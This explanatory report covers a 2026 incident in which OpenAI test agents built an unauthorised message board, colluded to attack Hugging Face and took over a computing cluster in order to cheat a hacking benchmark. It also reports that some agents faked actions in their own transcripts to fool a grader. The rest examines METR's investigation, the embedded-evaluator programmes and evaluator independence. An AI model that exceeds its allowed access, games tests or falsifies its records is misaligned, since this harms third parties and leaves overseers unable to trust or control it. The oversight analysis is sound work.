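On 8 July 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the company's AI agents set up a message board without permission. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Within three days, hundreds of them were using the board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

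Many of the test's tasks were impossible, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. They worked out early on how to produce correct answers, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have scored full marks with the answers they already had.

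According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. OpenAI discovered the attack only after a security alert on 19 July, when Hugging Face had already reported the break-in publicly. OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July.

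About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested. METR published that evaluation on 26 June, the same day that agents gained administrator access to a software store inside OpenAI. METR had taken some comfort from OpenAI's close monitoring of internal use. The breach arose from training and testing rather than ordinary staff use, so it doesn't directly refute METR's argument. But OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked another business, which makes its monitoring less reassuring.

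### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first is about what the agents did and why, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

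OpenAI had already announced that it would bring in METR, and the two agreed on terms the day after METR published its proposal. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work at OpenAI's offices. They described the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

| What METR proposed | What OpenAI provided |
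|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and a copy of the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
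| Searches of the training data for similar incidents, and experiments that remove parts of it | Neither, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

This was one of the narrower investigations that METR had also suggested starting with, because they could give the public basic facts sooner. Six of its seven questions closely matched questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was useful, because the impossible tasks had clearly encouraged the agents to cheat, but it also shifted attention from OpenAI's safeguards to the test. METR agreed not to assess those safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

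### Why the second and third visits mattered

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. METR started with about 80 selected transcripts and asked for more. It received another 200 or so, along with the full message board, which arrived late on the final day. In its first draft, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete the data was.

METR then asked for a broader set of transcripts, but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling the rest would take substantial time. During the second visit, METR tried to trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, only three came from agents whose transcripts it had. METR reported this as a serious limitation in its next draft. OpenAI repeated the check on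 a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited METR back to examine a much fuller set.

This time METR could trace nearly all of the 100 messages it sampled. It also learned that some agents had successfully falsified their own records. This was one of its most important findings, and it would have missed it if the investigation had kept to the original two days. METR's freedom to describe the gaps in its evidence probably helped it get the missing evidence, since OpenAI would otherwise have faced a public report with a large gap.

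### What METR found

METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. When the attack gathered pace, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment but joined because it might help the group cheat. Some agents risked ruining their own chances on the test by running experiments to collect information for the others. METR's searches found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

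The falsified records matter most for future investigations, because investigators rely on such transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained a faked action, in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool a grader they imagined, not human investigators. But METR could not rule out subtler tampering that it had missed.

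METR also had reason for caution because it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test. METR saw no sign that its AI assistants lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A rival company's model might have been less likely to adopt the agent's viewpoint, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

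METR also couldn't say why a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It did not look at what happened inside OpenAI's own network after 13 July, when agents took control of a research computing cluster. OpenAI described that part itself.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so the public would have learned a good deal without METR, but the press took the scale of the attack from METR's figures. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) called it "much larger than previously believed", because people had thought that only one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI described agents looking for solutions to their tasks as a primary cause, while METR thought the agents were mainly looking for clues about the grader. METR also listed the questions that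 no outsider had examined, information a company is unlikely to volunteer.

One of those questions was whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Nine days after METR's report, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and turned it into another message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes the Reuters story as saying that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". METR's findings about Hugging Face still stand, but the report's scope was so narrow that even a careful reader could have thought the problem was smaller than it was.

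### OpenAI's control over the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which might have helped readers understand why the agents behaved as they did.

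METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where OpenAI had made cuts. METR also put a statement at the top of its report saying that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI had announced METR's involvement in advance, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn without the public knowing, as companies could in METR's May review.

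OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made edits in response. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It acknowledged that its staff were aware while writing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

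METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Two experts quoted by Common Dreams were less satisfied because, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Such a body could have insisted on covering the questions OpenAI left out, while using the methods METR had just developed.

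### Anthropic agrees to an investigation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing transcripts of its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. METR's initial scan of its own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

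On 31 August, five days after METR published its findings on OpenAI, Anthropic committed to working with METR on an independent review of its own three incidents. Anthropic had already let METR review its sabotage reports, so it might have agreed to this without OpenAI's example. But that example had raised expectations. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive asking for a report "of comparable depth" to OpenAI's, with METR's findings in full and a publication date. He also asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished.

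Casar had good reasons to want an outsider involved. Anthropic had told him that one of its models, Mythos 5, correctly recognised that its planned action would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic gave him few results from its follow-up experiments on this and had not released the logs he requested. An investigator with access to the model could test whether it believed it was in a simulation or had only written that as an excuse. A single member of Congress can't force a company to provide that access, but his letter made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to publish less than OpenAI had.

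The investigation also gave METR a public role in Congress. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Hawley arguing that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified, offering lawmakers "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" and discussing both the Hugging Face attack and patterns across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators could therefore question someone whose organisation had examined the agents' transcripts.

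### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

The day after the hearing, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), reported that the case involved alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

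OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it didn't publicly specify them or connect them to METR.

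The three denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on 8 October. They said they had neither leaked concerns about monitoring GPT-6 Astra to the press nor behaved improperly with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, and Chan together give their individual accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that "Talking to METR was my job."
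- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

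Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them broke a rule, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and what it told the researchers is known only from their own accounts. Wang's account, if accurate, suggests that the company had different complaints against different people.

Both sides' claims about METR could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information the company has not approved, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens people who follow it. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. METR published more work on OpenAI's systems on 22 October, so the relationship lasted at least the first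 three weeks, although that project may have begun before the firings.

### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

METR's investigation shows how much an evaluator can learn from talking to a developer's researchers. OpenAI researchers explained that they had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which helped METR understand what the sample might be missing. Several said that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers. Another helped METR check that the nearly 19 million entries missing from its copy of the message board didn't contain more messages.

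METR could not have worked all this out from the transcripts. An outsider often doesn't know which file to request until an employee mentions that it exists. Staff can also correct an official answer, as METR hoped they would when it arranged private interviews about Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. If employees think an unapproved remark could get them fired, they will refer every question to a manager or a lawyer, and the evaluator will mostly hear the company's agreed version.

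OpenAI makes this worse by not giving details. If it had said that someone sent a particular kind of document through an unapproved channel, other employees would know what to avoid. There may be legal or privacy reasons not to discuss individual cases, but the company could still say what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first. OpenAI later introduced rules on publishing what employees say to evaluators, but these address only part of the problem.

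### METR's own security failures

Companies have reason to worry about what happens to information they share with outsiders. On 31 August 2026, METR described how attackers had broken into one of its researchers' systems in March. The researcher had been running AI agents on a personal server, using an app largely written by AI. A bug silently disabled the app's login, and an attacker found the site and asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing that the developer had given METR for free.

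METR was slow to notice the break-in because its large tests often produced strange errors and nobody was paying a bill that would have revealed the extra use. A month before the break-in, METR (2026) had published a description of its protections, including approved devices and several layers of access control, but these protections did not help when a researcher put a METR key on a personal server.

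The second incident came closer to exposing a company's secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up credentials. At the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer let anyone who knew how to exploit it access unpublished test data. The data was supposed to come only from less sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same part of the site, but METR found no indication that they discovered the flaw or obtained private data.

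METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and brought in an outside firm to attack its defences. It deserves credit for publishing an account that makes it look careless, but a company that reads the account could reasonably hesitate to give METR anything valuable. The information METR treats as most sensitive includes training methods, release dates and internal incidents, which is what it most needs to know when it investigates a company.

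These failures are a good reason to control how employees share files and to keep the most sensitive files on the company's premises, as OpenAI did during the Hugging Face investigation. They are a weaker reason to limit conversations. Neither incident began with an AI company employee telling METR too much, and a researcher who explains on site how OpenAI selected a set of transcripts doesn't put a copy of them on METR's servers.

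## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, September to December 2026

The METR team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices and went home. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should stay. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company. He suggested METR as one such organisation and wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

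The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would work there permanently, with the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, which is hard to arrange if companies cannot tell whether their rivals are doing so. He called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any commitment to slow down.

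### OpenAI makes the same promise

Sam Altman matched the pledge the same day. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's.

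This is the clearest case since 2022 of one developer following another. When OpenAI and Anthropic first let ARC Evals test their models, neither seemed to be copying the other. In September 2026 shared pressure gave both companies a reason to announce something, but it doesn't explain why they announced the same unusual measure on the same day and in the same words. The pressure came from the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

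Altman had copied a phrase whose meaning nobody had settled. A payroll clerk and the head of model training are both employees, but they can open very different files. Six days after the two pledges, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Altman had matched Anthropic's promise before either company published detailed terms, and it took another two months to learn what OpenAI would provide.

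### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei wrote that the idea had "precedent in the banking industry", where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The comparison helps explain why working on site is useful, since someone who is there every week learns which records exist and whom to ask about them. At OpenAI, METR learned how incomplete its transcripts were only because it returned after the first visit.

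The comparison fails because METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor works for the government and stays even if the bank dislikes the findings, whereas METR is an independent organization that Anthropic invited. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice", and accuses Amodei of using the comparison to sabotage real regulation. That accusation goes well beyond the evidence, since Amodei openly described the step as a voluntary commitment by Anthropic. But the comparison could easily lead readers who know how bank supervision works to assume that METR has powers it doesn't have.

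### What each company delivered

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more detail, including the limits on what Anthropic can redact.

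A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo, METR and Transluce were established outside evaluators, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Apollo and Transluce also published their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

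| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce's team |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, depending on the assessment |
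| Choice of questions | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Each assessor has a set subject; METR chooses its own priorities within one training run |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
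| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks | Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, and faces limits on publishing what they tell it |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce controls its own text but can't publish results on internal-only models. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |
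| Ending | Voluntary, so no law obliges Anthropic to continue | The pilots run for a fixed time; Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

Anthropic's terms are better for evaluators in almost every row. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI's programme is stronger on access to training than the table suggests. OpenAI agreed to give Apollo some of the checkpoints, training data and intervention records that Apollo called for in its July proposal for training-run assessments. Apollo will use this material to check whether training gave the models any incentive to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model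 for good results. METR can change its searches and experiments within that run as it learns more. If OpenAI delivers all this, it will go well beyond what Charnock and colleagues had found any company sharing about its training data.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that a good assessment requires expert evaluators and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early discussions to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic was already working with SecureBio.

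### What Apollo can't repeat

Under OpenAI's most unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI provides a formal statement, called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish the finding independently.

Suppose Apollo is checking whether any model has tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. An engineer mentions that a model switched off a logging tool in October and that her team repaired the tool without filing a report. Apollo searches the flagged incidents it can access but finds no record of this one, because nobody flagged it.

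Apollo then asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI provides it, Apollo can publish the incident. If OpenAI declines, Apollo needs other proof, such as the original logs, which may not be among the records OpenAI agreed to share. Without such proof, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was a minor dispute over wording or a model disabling its own monitoring.

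The rule is defensible because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. A formal statement also puts the company on record, as METR's assurance checklists did in 2025. But the rule lets the company under assessment decide which of its employees' remarks to confirm. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing what OpenAI researchers told it about earlier message boards.

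If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, NPR reported. An employee worried about a cover-up is unlikely to want that. The rule came about six weeks after news broke that OpenAI had fired METR's technical contact.

### Models the public won't read about

Transluce will spend its six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models.

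This limit is serious because most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran on a model of this kind. If Transluce found early signs of similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

The finding would at least reach people outside the team responsible. Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and its members can know about a problem without the public or lawmakers hearing of it.

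Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Later evaluators could use that list in their own negotiations, and lawmakers could use it to see which kinds of access a company is least willing to give.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion about the whole programme. He praised OpenAI for choosing credible partners and useful subjects when nobody was forcing it to, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling an agreement with the White House, which he found plausible, and had not mentioned Altman's own, stronger pledge.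 He hoped the company would treat the pilots as a step towards fuller access, not a replacement for it. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, according to a heading in his article.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. She argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

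Internal messages are useful for a similar reason, because colleagues who complain to each other about a failing safeguard haven't prepared their words for an evaluator. For its August risk report, Anthropic had already given its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model finished in 24 minutes, and its review began with a note that it had a conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment. An outside evaluator could run the same kind of search without that conflict.

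OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. That is probably true, but this is scoped access to important systems, and Altman had promised something broader.

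Apollo's position is harder to defend. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much less access. It accurately called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation, and it treated its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. If Apollo had refused, the public would have learned nothing about how OpenAI's training affects scheming. But the next company may offer the same terms and cite Apollo's agreement as proof that a serious evaluator can work under them.

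The episode shows that OpenAI's public promise had some effect. Journalists and bloggers could compare the company's terms with Altman's words, and OpenAI had to explain the difference. Nobody could have criticised the company this way in 2023, when it had promised evaluators very little.

### METR's autumn reports

Between 22 September and 5 November, METR published four assessments of Anthropic's models and research, none of which clearly came from the new arrangement.

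METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks before Anthropic announced the access, according to METR's list of updates. On 20 October, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, on models that might act against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they started before the announcement and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

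The two reports of 5 November came from a much deeper investigation. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, benchmark scores and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. The work overlapped with the embedded programme but can't have started because of it, since the work began a month before Amodei's pledge.

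METR employees also stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents during the year.

### What the private risk report added

One of the November reports concerned a claim in Anthropic's August risk report about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

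METR had access to the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain and gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

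The rounding mattered because it bore on a threshold that Anthropic had set to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. The public version was true, since the central estimate was below two, but it hid how close to two the estimate was, and nobody outside could have discovered this without reading the private version.

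### Twice as fast, without most of the evidence

In its other November report, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that their abilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

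The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap:

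- Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look steeper than it was.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it was substantially unsure of this too.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have an estimate and a set of benchmark results consistent with a wide range of possibilities, and must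 rely on METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

News reports made the estimate look more certain. AP (2026) began its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes METR's conclusion, but it omits that the estimate was limited to well-specified tasks and that the real figure may have been closer to 1.3.

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is one of the better reasons for a redaction. If METR had published how Anthropic speeds up its research, rivals might have copied the methods, undermining Amodei's plan to slow the industry. Unfortunately, lawmakers need much the same evidence to judge whether AI is starting to improve itself.

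Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted report and the missing information. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide either. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. An MP who relies on the estimate therefore has to trust METR, even though METR had more access than evaluators usually get.

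The redaction rights in this report were also much wider than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced on 15 October. METR had started the work in August, so the report may have fallen under an older agreement. Outsiders can't tell how narrow the October categories are in practice until METR publishes something under those terms. One of Anthropic's examples, information about model architecture, could cover a lot.

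Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal view, anticipated this difficulty in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" put "the cart before the horse". Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider can confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She argued that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. METR's November estimate, however careful, still relies on a good deal of judgement that readers can't inspect.

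### Is METR independent enough?

Four days after Amodei's pledge, Gyges published the fullest case against relying on METR. It starts with personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm would normally count as too conflicted to audit it, and argues that many METR staff might fail that test at Anthropic.

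METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any that remain in the reports they affect. Disclosure is useful, but readers still have to judge how much a friendship might have softened a report's wording. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR could easily afford this, and outsiders would learn more from the review than from METR's own assurances.

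The financial argument is reasonable but weaker. METR says its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, but not the AI companies or their staff. Gyges argues that the companies still pay METR by giving it free use of their models, which they normally sell. But with its current funding, METR could have paid for the model use in its Hugging Face investigation. Its reliance on the companies for access to unreleased models is a bigger problem.

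Gyges also describes METR's financial links to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient supported the organisation that METR grew out of. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges admits being unable to prove that anyone gave RAND the money with METR in mind. The connections show how few people fund, build and evaluate these systems, which is a problem for an industry that wants the public to trust its evaluators, but they don't show that a donor influenced any finding.

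METR's published work is the best evidence that it does not only want to please Anthropic. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR faulted the survey of model use for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In November, it announced that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence and that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

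None of these findings forced Anthropic to delay or withdraw a product, so we can't infer from them how METR would behave if it had to publish a finding that did. An evaluator can be honest about weak arguments and still hesitate to publish a conclusion that could end its access.

Gyges's point about numbers is harder to answer. METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Its six people at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has also promised work inside OpenAI. Six capable people can investigate a few important claims well, but they can't follow everything a company that size does, or do the same at every frontier developer.

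### Accenture and Goodfire

Anthropic responded to the shortage of evaluators partly by bringing in a much larger organisation. On 18 September it announced that the consulting company Accenture would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this field.

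That is far more money than METR has ever announced, and it could train many evaluators. But Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to help large organisations use Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it, according to Anthropic (2025). If an Accenture evaluator found a serious fault in Claude, colleagues might have to explain it to clients they had encouraged to adopt the model.

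Anthropic's partnership with Accenture fits awkwardly with its own criteria. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard because it is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but unlike METR, it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. Anthropic defended the choice by citing Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. In June it had suggested government or pooled industry money, which would make evaluators' income depend much less on any one developer than this partnership does.

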